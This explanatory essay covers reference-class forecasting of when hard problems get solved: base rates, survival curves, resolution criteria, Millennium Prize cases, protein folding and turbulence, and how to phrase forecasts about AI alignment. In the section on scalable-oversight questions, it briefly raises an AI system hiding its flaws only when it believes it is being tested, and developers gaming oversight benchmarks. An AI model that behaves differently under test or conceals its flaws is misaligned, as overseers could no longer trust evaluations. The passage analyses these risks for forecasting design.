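# Reference classes for forecasting when a hard scientific problem will yield

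## What a forecast about a hard problem consists of

Some problems in science and mathematics stay open for decades, and people who fund them, work on them or depend on the answer want to know when they will be solved. A forecast gives the probability of a solution by certain dates, such as 2030 and 2040, and the probability that the problem is never solved. Forecasters usually start from the record of earlier problems. They pick a reference class, which is a set of comparable past cases with known outcomes or waiting times, and use it to find a base rate, which is how often or how fast the event occurred in that class. Then they adjust for how the present case differs. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this method in the 1970s, with book sales as their main example. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, can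 also ask when their own open problems will be solved.

### The curriculum project

Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that in the 1970s he persuaded officials in Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making. The team included teachers, psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert on curricula. It met every Friday for about a year and produced a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman then asked each member to write down privately how long the group would need to give the ministry a finished draft. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

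Kahneman next asked Fox how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that none of the others had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years to finish the book. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

Fox had known both the plan and the history all along but had not connected them until Kahneman's question. The first guesses took the inside view, which is forecasting from the details of the case at hand, here the chapters still to write and the pace of the first two. Fox's second answer took the outside view, which is forecasting from similar past cases. The inside view tends to underestimate how long a project will take because many different things can delay it. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive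 Prediction*, give the example of a building that opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. With ten independent obstacles at 10% apiece, a plan has a 35% chance of avoiding them all.

One good forecast proves little, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's answer a fluke. Larger samples show that the inside view errs in one direction. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that rail projects overran their cost forecasts by 44.7% on average and roads by 20.4%, with no improvement over seventy years of data. If forecasters had only lacked good models, their errors would have scattered around zero and shrunk with time. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and promoters who bias their estimates to win approval. A scientist whose grant depends on a problem looking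 tractable is subject to the same optimism and the same incentive.

### The steps

Kahneman and Tversky set out a procedure in five steps and worked it through for a publisher who wants to predict a book's sales.

1. Choose a reference class. It could be other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, at least its average and its spread. Suppose such books sell 4,000 copies on average.
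3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The publisher likes the manuscript and guesses 12,000.
4. Judge how well guesses of this kind predict outcomes, as a correlation ρ between 0 (no relation) and 1 (perfect prediction). A publisher who would rank two manuscripts correctly 80% of the time can use 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 as a rough value.
5. Pull the guess toward the class average:

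corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

For the book, this gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The forecaster ignores the manuscript and predicts the average when ρ is 0, and keeps the original guess when ρ is 1. Insight into the case also narrows the range of plausible outcomes less than most people expect. Under standard assumptions, the range for a single book is √(1 − ρ²) times the range for its class, so a correlation of 0.4 narrows it by only 8%. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this approach to improve practice, and said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

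Dan Lovallo and Kahneman restated the steps for managers in 2003, using a film as the example instead of the book. Their published calculation, which the online chapter *The outside view* reproduces, applies the weight the wrong way round. For a guess of $95 million, a class average of $40 million and a correlation of 0.6, it gives $62 million, whereas the 1977 rule gives $73 million. Using the published version means adjusting good forecasters' guesses more than bad forecasters' guesses. Flyvbjerg and co-authors apply the rule correctly in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). They adjust a guess of $4 billion for a railway to $5.2 billion, given a class average of $7 billion.

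Lovallo and Kahneman's advice on the first step holds up better. A manager planning a chemical plant that uses a new process will think first of existing plants that make the same chemical. Other plants that used new processes may be a better guide, because the novelty of the process may affect the outcome more than the product does.

Flyvbjerg's version has three steps: find a class broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, and place the project within it. The first practical use came in 2004, on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had budgeted £255 million plus a 25% allowance, or about £319 million. Reviewers used the record of 46 comparable rail projects to put the likely cost at £357 million, with an even chance of exceeding it. A client who would accept only a 20% risk of going over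 needed a budget of £400 million.

### The reference class problem

Every version of the procedure begins with choosing a reference class, which requires judgment. Anything has indefinitely many properties, so it belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the event of interest may have a different frequency in each. The logician John Venn saw this difficulty by 1876. Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* quotes his remark that "each individual thing has not one distinct and appropriate class or group".

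The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), states the problem in general form: the probability of a proposition can change with how one classifies it. Philosophers usually treat this as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some group. Hájek argues that the rival accounts have versions of the same problem, including subjectivism, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. The mathematics of probability keeps the numbers consistent once someone has chosen a class, but it doesn't determine which class to choose.

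The choice of reference class often hardly matters. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter for beginners, estimates the chance, as of November 2021, that Joe Biden would be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 (84%) had run their full length. Excluding presidents who left office earlier in their terms than the point Biden had reached raises the figure to 92%. Mortality tables for a 78-year-old man give 85%.

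Unsolved problems are harder to forecast. The Hodge conjecture, for example, is a still-open question about which features of a geometric space come from pieces that polynomial equations describe. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) traces to a meeting in Paris in 2000. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of another, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002. Two more were solved in 2026, both with the help of AI. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the prime numbers.

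The usual unit for comparing reference classes is the hazard rate, the chance per year that somebody solves an open problem. At a rate of 2%, one open problem in fifty is solved each year. For the top two rows of the table below, the rate is the number of solutions divided by the total years the problems stood open (about 161 years for the first row and 29 for the second). The bottom row uses the share of problems solved in 2026 up to early December.

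| Class containing the Hodge conjecture | Solved | Hazard rate | Chance of a solution within ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven Millennium problems, 2000–2026 | 3 of 7 | 1.9% | 17% |
| The two about shapes (Poincaré and Hodge), 2000–2026 | 1 of 2 | 3.4% | 29% |
| The six still open when 2026 began, in 2026 only | 2 of 6 | 33% | 98% |

The grouping by shapes follows Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but a class of two is too small to rely on. The full set of seven has the most data, nearly all of it from years when mathematicians had little or no useful AI. The 2026 class best matches the tools of the coming decade, but it covers a single year, and the four remaining problems may well be the hardest. Venn described this tradeoff, in which a more specific class fits the case better until it contains too little data for useful statistics.

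Some habits help a little in choosing a reference class. In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman suggested using more than one class and thinking harder when they disagree. The beginners' chapter recommends simple classes and warns against tailoring one to a conclusion, citing an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election after placing him in a class of candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president". Statistical methods help more when someone makes many predictions at once, as *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues. The paper concedes that these methods cannot solve the problem for an individual case, so they don't settle which class to use for the Hodge conjecture.

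### Why a date is harder to forecast than a cost

Kahneman and Tversky doubted that their method applied to such problems. They listed the date of an effective cure for leukemia among problems that are "essentially unique", with little or no record of similar cases, so that an expert has only the details to go by. But in the same paper they noted that, while development costs are hard to compare across technologies, percentage overruns are much easier to compare because they depend on how realistic planners are. One can recast the leukemia question in a similar way by asking how long medical problems of comparable standing have stayed open. Kahneman and Lovallo also warned, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), that decision makers have a strong tendency to see their problems as unique, so the feeling of uniqueness is weak evidence that no reference class exists.

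Other difficulties remain after the recasting. A problem is solved only once, so it has no earlier solutions from which to estimate a rate. Its base rate is also a less direct guide to probability than a share of a population. If 5% of people have red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having it. But Beck points out that if a country tested a long-range missile in 5% of past years, the chance of a test next year need not be 5%, because political decisions drive the tests. The chance of a solution can likewise differ from the past rate, because it depends on how many people work on the problem and with what tools, and both change.

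Finished railways all have a final cost, but a list of hard problems always includes some that are still open. These cases are censored, meaning we know only that their waiting time exceeds some figure. For the Hodge conjecture, that figure is 26 years, counting from 2000. Dropping the censored cases leaves only the solved problems, which makes problems in the class seem to be solved faster than they are.

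Some problems may never be solved. Fox's answer allowed for this, with a 40% chance of no textbook and seven to ten years for the teams that finished. Since only 60% of teams succeeded, half of all teams had finished only when five-sixths of the successful ones had, which puts the median toward the top of that range. The class has no average waiting time because some of the waits never end, so the correction formula in step 5, which needs an average, can't be used. Forecasters of dates therefore use a survival curve, which gives the share of problems still unsolved a given number of years after they were posed. At a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, 82% of problems are still unsolved after ten years, half after about 34 years (the half-life of the class), and 36% after fifty. Estimating survival curves from real lists of problems takes more care than this calculation.

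Forecasts can be judged afterward by their calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of a hundred events that a forecaster gave a 20% chance, about twenty should happen. People are poorly calibrated without practice. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth typically fell outside more than 25% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Weather forecasters, who learn the outcome after every forecast, did well. Someone predicting when a forty-year-old problem will be solved gets almost no such feedback.

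The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. To use the score on a hard problem, a forecaster has to replace "when will it be solved?" with questions that have deadlines, such as whether a solution will exist by the end of 2035.

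### Open alignment problems

An open alignment problem is an unsolved question about how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. One example is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves. An engineer can read and test a short program, but needs another reason to trust a million lines that a model wrote overnight. Another example is interpretability, which means trying to work out from the numbers inside a model what it is computing and why it gives its answers. A third is how trained values generalize, such as whether a model that learned to act honestly in one range of situations will still do so in situations its training never covered.

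People want dates for these problems because other decisions depend on them. Developers planning more capable systems need to know whether they will have the means to supervise them in time. Funders have to split money between seeking a full solution and building stopgaps, and governments have to decide whether to delay a system's release until there is a full solution. Suppose a company expects to have, in five years, a system whose work nobody can check. If the hazard rate for scalable oversight is 2% a year, the chance of a solution by then is about 10%, and the company needs a plan that works without one. If the rate is 15%, the chance is about 56%. Experts could defend either rate, depending on which past problems they used for comparison.

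## Deciding what would count as a solution

A question with a deadline also needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast event has happened. Given the question "Will anyone prove the Hodge conjecture by the end of 2030?", one forecaster may count the day a correct proof appears online and another the day an official body recognizes it, and those days can be years apart. When the deadline is close, the choice between them can change the forecast more than a serious disagreement about the science.

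### The LEAP question

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, it asked respondents for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also covers 58 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public.

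The median expert gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. The groups gave similar answers, but individuals disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less. For 2040, a tenth put it at 95% or more and another tenth at 10% or less.

Much of this disagreement was about AI. Respondents with high forecasts cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and those with low forecasts answered that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. But respondents also disagreed about the question itself. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the full wording. The answer depends on "credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found", where CMI is the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. If CMI reports nothing, the answer is No. The solution also has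 to come from AI, or from people who testify that AI helped substantially. To judge "substantially", five mathematicians from the relevant field vote on whether AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

The Clay Mathematics Institute is deliberately slow to recognize a solution. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear first in a qualifying publication, normally a refereed journal. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must have accepted the result, before Clay decides whether to appoint a committee of three or more people to examine it. Clay has sole discretion at every stage and does not have to explain its decisions.

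Many respondents with low forecasts thought the two-year wait made a qualifying solution by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI achieved. For example, suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster sees a 15% chance each year that AI produces a first proof. The chance of a proof by the end of 2030 is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. If a proof counts only after a year at a journal and two years of waiting, it has to exist by the end of 2027, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.85², or 28%. Doubling the yearly chance to 30% would raise the forecast to 51%, which is less than removing the delay would.

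### How a superforecaster reached 2%, 40% and 80%

Dan Mayland, a coauthor of the LEAP work, describes in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* how he begins with a question's wording and looks for "almost legalistic" details that might decide the outcome. He took "solved" to mean that Clay recognizes the solution, and looked up Clay's conditions. For a Yes by the end of 2027, somebody would have had to publish a solution before the end of 2025, and Clay would have had to approve it as soon as its two-year waiting period ended. He gave this a 2% chance, and noted that Clay took seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

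Mayland next estimated a base rate. One problem had been solved in the 25 years since Clay announced the prizes, but he counted from before 2000 because the problems are much older. He put their average age at roughly 100 years. For seven problems, that makes one solution in about 700 problem-years, and at that rate the chance that at least one of the remaining six will be solved in fifteen years is about 12%. His forecast for 2040 was 80%, so most of it came from other evidence.

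The largest influence on Mayland's forecast was a remark early in 2025 by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether this was hype. He also thought that very powerful AI was fairly likely by 2040, and that problems that are extremely hard for people might be easier for machines. When asked whether AI's progress on mathematical benchmarks was a useful reference class, he said he didn't know. He then imagined that his forecast had proved wrong, considered why, and concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it. He settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

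His figure for 2030 was about twice the medians for the experts (20.4%) and the other superforecasters (20.5%). Mayland suggests the others may have given less weight to the DeepMind remark or more weight to Clay's fine print. The numbers alone can't show which, because a forecaster who sees a 40% chance of a proof in time and a 50% chance that Clay then acts before the deadline will answer 20%, and so will one who expects Clay to act promptly but gives AI only a 20% chance of finding a proof.

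### When the proof exists and the question stays open

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated solution, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) came out the same day, so a forecasting question that relied on press reports could have resolved within hours.

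The Clay Mathematics Institute was more cautious. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". In December, the institute called the news that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been "found and formally verified" a moment of enormous historic significance. It added that reaching the required human understanding would be arduous.

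Someone resolving the LEAP question could treat these statements as credible reports from Clay that a solution has been found. The question doesn't mention a prize, so it could resolve Yes before the end of 2027. On Mayland's reading, however, Clay's full conditions apply. Clay's rules let it relax the requirement of a refereed journal if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. Even if Clay accepted OpenAI's own posting as the publication, the two years would run until September 2028. If they started with a journal paper in late 2027, they would run until late 2029, and a committee would still have to meet. If Clay took seven years again, recognition would come in 2033. On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question, and perhaps the 2030 question too, would therefore resolve No even though AI had solved the problem in 2026.

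This has odd effects on scoring. If the 2027 question resolves No, Mayland's 2% gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, while a forecaster who foresaw the proof and said 90% gets 0.81. If it resolves Yes, the scores are 0.96 and 0.01, respectively. Benjamin Todd, a writer on the LEAP panel, gave 7% for 2027. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he calls this forecast "woefully off". That is a fair judgment of his view of AI, but he also notes that formal validation could take several years, in which case his 7% will score very well.

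Other forecasting questions about the same problems use different rules for what counts as a solution. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, a betting market, requires Clay to announce an award. *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*, from the prediction site Manifold, requires AI to be the principal solver but doesn't require Clay's recognition. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a paper in a peer-reviewed journal.

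| Question | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Clay reports a solution by AI, or by people with substantial help from AI | 20% by the end of 2030 |
| Solflare | Clay awards the prize for a proof, not for a disproof | 38% before 2030 |
| *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* | AI is the principal solver, a journal publishes the solution and mathematicians accept it | 35% before 2032 |
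| Metaculus | AI operates independently and a journal publishes the solution | Even odds by December 2035 |

Different people made these forecasts at different times, so wording explains only part of the variation, but it could still decide who gets paid. OpenAI's result shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that this amounts to a disproof. Clay accepts an answer in either direction for this problem, but the Solflare market generally excludes disproofs, so it might not count a Navier–Stokes prize. OpenAI has said it will not claim the money. Clay doesn't take applications, but it may decline to make an award if it can't settle who deserves the credit. A question tied to the prize could stay at No long after every specialist had accepted the proof.

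Traders may also overlook such rules. Those in the Solflare market put the chance of an award before 2028 at 13%, but Clay's two-year wait means the qualifying publication would have to appear by the end of 2025. None of the six problems had an accepted solution by then.

### Four things that "solved" can mean

These differences in wording reflect four separate events: somebody finds a result, experts accept it, it works in practice, and it meets the need that made people care about the problem. The table applies them to a Millennium problem, a new drug and scalable oversight.

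| Event | Millennium problem | New drug | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result found | A correct proof exists | Chemists have a compound that will turn out to work | Somebody devises a method that will turn out to work |
| Experts accept it | Mathematicians agree that the proof is right | A regulator approves the drug | Independent researchers agree that the method works |
| It works in practice | Other mathematicians build on the proof | Ordinary patients recover | Developers use the method and it catches real errors |
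| Need met | People understand why the statement is true | Few people still suffer from the disease | People can safely rely on AI work that they cannot check |

The time between events varies widely by field. For drugs that reach the market, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites an average of 10.5 years from the first phase of human trials to approval. Use then grows gradually, and a typical new drug earns about half its eventual peak revenue in its third year on sale. In mathematics, a computer check can establish within days that a proof is correct. Understanding the proof may take much longer, and Clay lists deepening human understanding as a purpose of its prizes.

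The events don't have to happen in this order. Regulators keep unproven drugs off the market, but an AI developer can build a supervision method into its products before anyone has shown that it works. A forecaster who counts adoption as a solution may put the date years too early, while one who waits for every expert to agree may put it years too late for a company that needs the method now.

### What people have asked about alignment

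In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within four years. The company said that success would include convincing researchers in machine learning and safety that the problem had been solved.

To turn that goal into a forecasting question, whoever writes the question has to list the core challenges, since a method for supervising AI systems might leave open how their values generalize. The writer also has to specify which researchers must agree that the challenges have been solved, and how many. Researchers can't test a method on superintelligent systems before such systems exist, so they would have to extrapolate from weaker ones, and reasonable people could disagree about how far to trust the extrapolation. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, so the writer would also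 need to decide whether a solution from anyone else counts.

Researchers may also disagree about what evidence should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI risk and people skeptical of it to find which future events would shift their views. According to its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the events that mattered most to the worried group tended to concern alignment research. The skeptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

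Forecasting sites handle vague questions differently. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve a question. Metaculus' *Question writing* describes a policy of rejecting questions that would take them more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless the subject is important enough. "Will alignment be solved by 2035?" would normally need a stand-in that an administrator can look up, such as a statement by a named organization. On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually decides the answer, so traders are partly predicting that person's opinion, and those who don't know the person have little basis for predicting it.

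*Long list of AI questions* words many of its questions for a "resolution council", a group that would rule on matters of judgment, and marks some others as impossible to resolve with reasonable effort. *Best practices for question writing* lists ambiguity first among common failures and gives "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example of a term with too many meanings. "Alignment" has at least as many, which is part of why questions about it are hard to resolve.

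### Three questions in place of one

A forecaster can replace "alignment is solved" with narrower questions that can be resolved. The three below concern scalable oversight, and their thresholds are only illustrative. LEAP has used each of these forms for other subjects, so some of their problems are already known.

> By the end of 2030, will an independent test show that reviewers using some oversight method catch at least 95% of 500 serious flaws planted in AI-written work that they could not check unaided, and wrongly flag at most 5% of 500 sound pieces?

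A measured threshold leaves little room to dispute the result, but it also gives developers a target. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. The simplest way to game this test is to take it repeatedly. A method that really catches 93% of flaws has about a 4% chance of reaching 95% on any one test by luck. Over twenty tests with fresh material, its chance of passing at least once is nearly 60%. Limiting developers to one registered attempt a year would mostly prevent this.

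Another way is to train on the test material. LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, allows for this by letting the organizers adjust or throw out a score if training on the problems substantially raised it. FrontierMath turned out to be a fairly good guide to mathematical discovery. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and making new discoveries, but AI reached 94% on the benchmark by September 2026, the month of the Navier–Stokes announcement. Tests of oversight may be a less reliable guide. Whether a mathematical answer is correct doesn't depend on whether the system knows it is being tested, but a system might hide its flaws only when it believes nobody is testing it. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than the ones a capable system would make, or conceal, on its own.

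> In December 2030, will most of a panel of 51 researchers, chosen at random from people with recent peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, agree that developers can reliably supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check?

A panel can weigh evidence that no single test captures. LEAP plans to ask its members in December 2030 whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid, and to recruit a similar mix of people if the panel has changed too much by then. A small panel may also fail to reflect the majority view in its field. If 60% of a field agrees with a statement, a majority of five randomly chosen members will agree only 68% of the time, compared with about 93% for 51 members. LEAP's vote on "substantial" assistance uses five mathematicians, so even someone who knew exactly what the field thought could be quite unsure of the verdict.

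Adding members would not remove a bias they share. Many safety researchers work for AI developers or hope to, and developers could influence the verdict by choosing which results to publish. Researchers who never considered the problem hard may declare it solved on weak evidence. "Reliably" could also mean something different by 2030, as people get used to systems that occasionally fail.

> During 2030, will at least three of the five largest AI developers use an oversight method on most of the code their systems write, with outside audits showing fewer than one serious missed error per 10,000 tasks?

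This question is the closest to what a company or government needs to know. It resembles LEAP's question about the share of US ride-hailing trips in cars that meet a published standard for self-driving. Mayland worried that the standards body might change its definition and that other companies might report less openly than Waymo, the only operator at the time. Both worries apply to oversight, because there is no standard definition of a serious missed error and developers have reasons not to publish their missed errors.

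The failure rate is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 10,000, auditors would have to examine about 30,000 tasks and find no missed errors. People cannot easily check these tasks, so the auditors would need a slower and more expensive method, or would have to wait for the errors to cause visible trouble. A developer could also cut its rate by a factor of ten without improving its systems, by recording each large task as ten small ones. An average rate can also hide rare disasters. At ten million tasks a year, a rate just under the threshold still allows almost 1,000 serious missed errors, and one of them might do more harm than all the others combined.

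A forecaster could require a Yes on all three questions. A developer that had trained on the test would then still have to convince the panel and pass the audit. But the combined answer can come no sooner than the slowest of the three, which would be too late for a company that has to decide in early 2030 whether to release a system.

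## What protein folding, turbulence, Fermat's theorem and cancer show

Once a forecaster has decided what would count as a solution, they need past problems to compare with the present one. The four standard ones are predicting how proteins fold, understanding turbulence, proving Fermat's last theorem and curing cancer. Their histories are useful because they show what evidence forecasters had at the time and how much warning it gave them. People tend to use the problems less usefully, as slogans, mentioning protein folding when they expect a breakthrough and cancer when they expect a long wait.

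### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme with chemicals and found that it recovered its shape and function once he removed them. The amino acid sequence therefore had to determine the shape, so in principle someone could compute the shape from the sequence. Meanwhile, experimenters worked out structures one at a time. The public archive of known structures held seven when it opened in 1971 and about 170,000 by 2020.

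For decades it was hard to tell how well the computer methods worked, because modelers could test them on proteins whose shapes they already knew. In 1994, researchers started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a blind contest held every two years. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The organizers collect proteins whose structures experimenters are about to solve or have not yet published, and send out only the sequences. Groups usually have three weeks to return their predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. In 2020, 97 groups from 19 countries took part.

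The main score, from 0 to 100, averages the percentages of the chain that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. The practical ceiling is about 90, because the experimental structures used for comparison also contain errors.

The table below shows the best median scores, from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, and the accuracy of contact prediction, from Kryshtafovych and colleagues. Contact prediction means identifying pairs of amino acids that are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein.

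| Contest | Best median score | Accuracy of the most confident contact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 47 | Not yet assessed |
| 2002 | About 60 | About 20% |
| 2014 | About 60 | About 20% |
| 2016 | About 60 | Just under 50% |
| 2018 | At least 66 | About 70% |
| 2020 | 92.4 | No further improvement |

Extending the main score's trend in a straight line would have given very different dates depending on when the forecast was made. In 2002, the score had risen 13 points in eight years, and at that pace it would reach 90 around 2021. That forecast would have been almost exactly right, but only by accident, since the score then stood still for 14 years. By 2016, the average pace since 1994 gave a date of about 2067. In 2018, the first entry from AlphaFold, a program by the company DeepMind, raised the winning score by more than 10%. A forecaster who expected progress to continue at that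 new pace, three points a year, would still have predicted a score of 90 in about 2026, but AlphaFold 2 reached it in 2020.

The contact scores gave an earlier signal. Better statistical methods more than doubled them between 2014 and 2016, while the main score was still flat. At just under 50%, they were still too low to improve the predicted structures much, but when they reached 70%, the structures improved and the main score jumped. A forecaster who knew that contacts were the bottleneck had about four years' notice, compared with two for someone who watched only the main score. The long plateau in scores was also misleading, because the amount of relevant sequence data grew enormously during it.

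Experts' assumptions about how the problem would be solved were no better a guide than the trend line. In 2008, the organizers added a category for refining rough structures because they thought data-based methods would hit a limit and only physical simulation could reach atomic accuracy. AlphaFold 2 reached it with deep learning, and no refinement of any other group's model came close. Comparing resources would not have identified the winner either. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other groups together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but divided among competing teams. Those teams were improving too. By 2020, public prediction servers did about as well as the best entrants of 2018, so a good solution would probably have arrived within a few more contests even without DeepMind.

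Even here the date of the solution depends on the criterion. Most targets were within reach in 2018 by the classical standard, which is getting the fold right. If predictions must match experiments, the date is 2020, when about two-thirds of the targets scored above 90, a level at which CASP described the remaining differences as about the size of experimental errors. Some scientists accept neither date, because AlphaFold 2 learned from the sequences of related proteins, which play no part in a protein's actual folding, and because it predicts the final shape without showing how the protein gets there.

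Kryshtafovych and colleagues answer the first objection with the 2020 results, in which accuracy on the hardest targets didn't fall when few related sequences were available. The second objection partly rests on a 1968 argument that a chain has too many possible shapes to search through, so it must follow a specific path. They call this fallacious, because the chain's energy falls as it folds and guides it toward the right shape. But they agree that the method doesn't simulate short-term motion, and that a lack of data made proteins that change shape or have no fixed shape hard to assess. A drug developer who needed to know how a protein moves therefore still had no solution after newspapers had reported the problem solved. Groups of proteins bound together were another gap. In the 2022 contest, according to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*, AlphaFold 2 reliably predicted the separate parts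 of large proteins but was less successful at predicting how the parts were oriented.

### Turbulence

Turbulence, often called the last great unsolved problem of classical physics, is two problems. Mathematicians want to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids, always have well-behaved solutions. Engineers want to predict the drag on a wing or the mixing in an engine with a practical amount of computation. Progress on one problem is very little evidence of progress on the other.

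The mathematical question took shape in 1934, when Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalized sense but could not show that they stay smooth. The alternative is a singularity, or "blow-up", in which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the 2026 proof, lists the main partial results since Leray. One group showed that singularities could occupy only a tiny set of points in space and time. Terence Tao produced a blow-up in a simplified version of the equations. Others showed that generalized solutions need not be unique. No single score could combine these results, because some limited where a blow-up could happen and others made one look more plausible. A forecaster couldn't tell from them how much work remained, or even which answer was right.

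Opinion on whether the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up shifted during the 2010s. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," the mathematician Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine. In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used simulations to find a likely blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, inside a cylinder. Most of the field then followed their computer-based approach. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Córdoba's doctoral student, instead stacked infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow so that together they blow up, in a 2021 dissertation. By 2023, he and Córdoba had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only by pushing the fluid with an irregular outside force, whereas the Clay problem requires a smooth one.

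In hindsight, that was the gap to watch, but at the time the approach was one of several, and unfashionable. *Navier--Stokes Existence or Breakdown*, notes from a June 2026 lecture by Javier Gómez-Serrano, describes the problem as still open and reports major conceptual progress in recent years. Specialists could have said the same three months or thirty years before a proof.

#### The proof of September 2026

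Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach with the help of AI models. Progress was slow until August 15, 2026, when they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. A computer check confirmed it a week later. They were still trying to make the AI-written argument readable when rumors about it spread.

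OpenAI heard on September 1 that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and set an unreleased model to work on all six that were still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the researcher Noam Brown, according to The Pioneer. The company told some groups of AI agents to prove that Navier–Stokes solutions stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up, and it also gave them easier problems. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force, a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The winning group grew to about 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and had a proof on September 5. Another model took 17 more hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. Quanta Magazine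 quotes an estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

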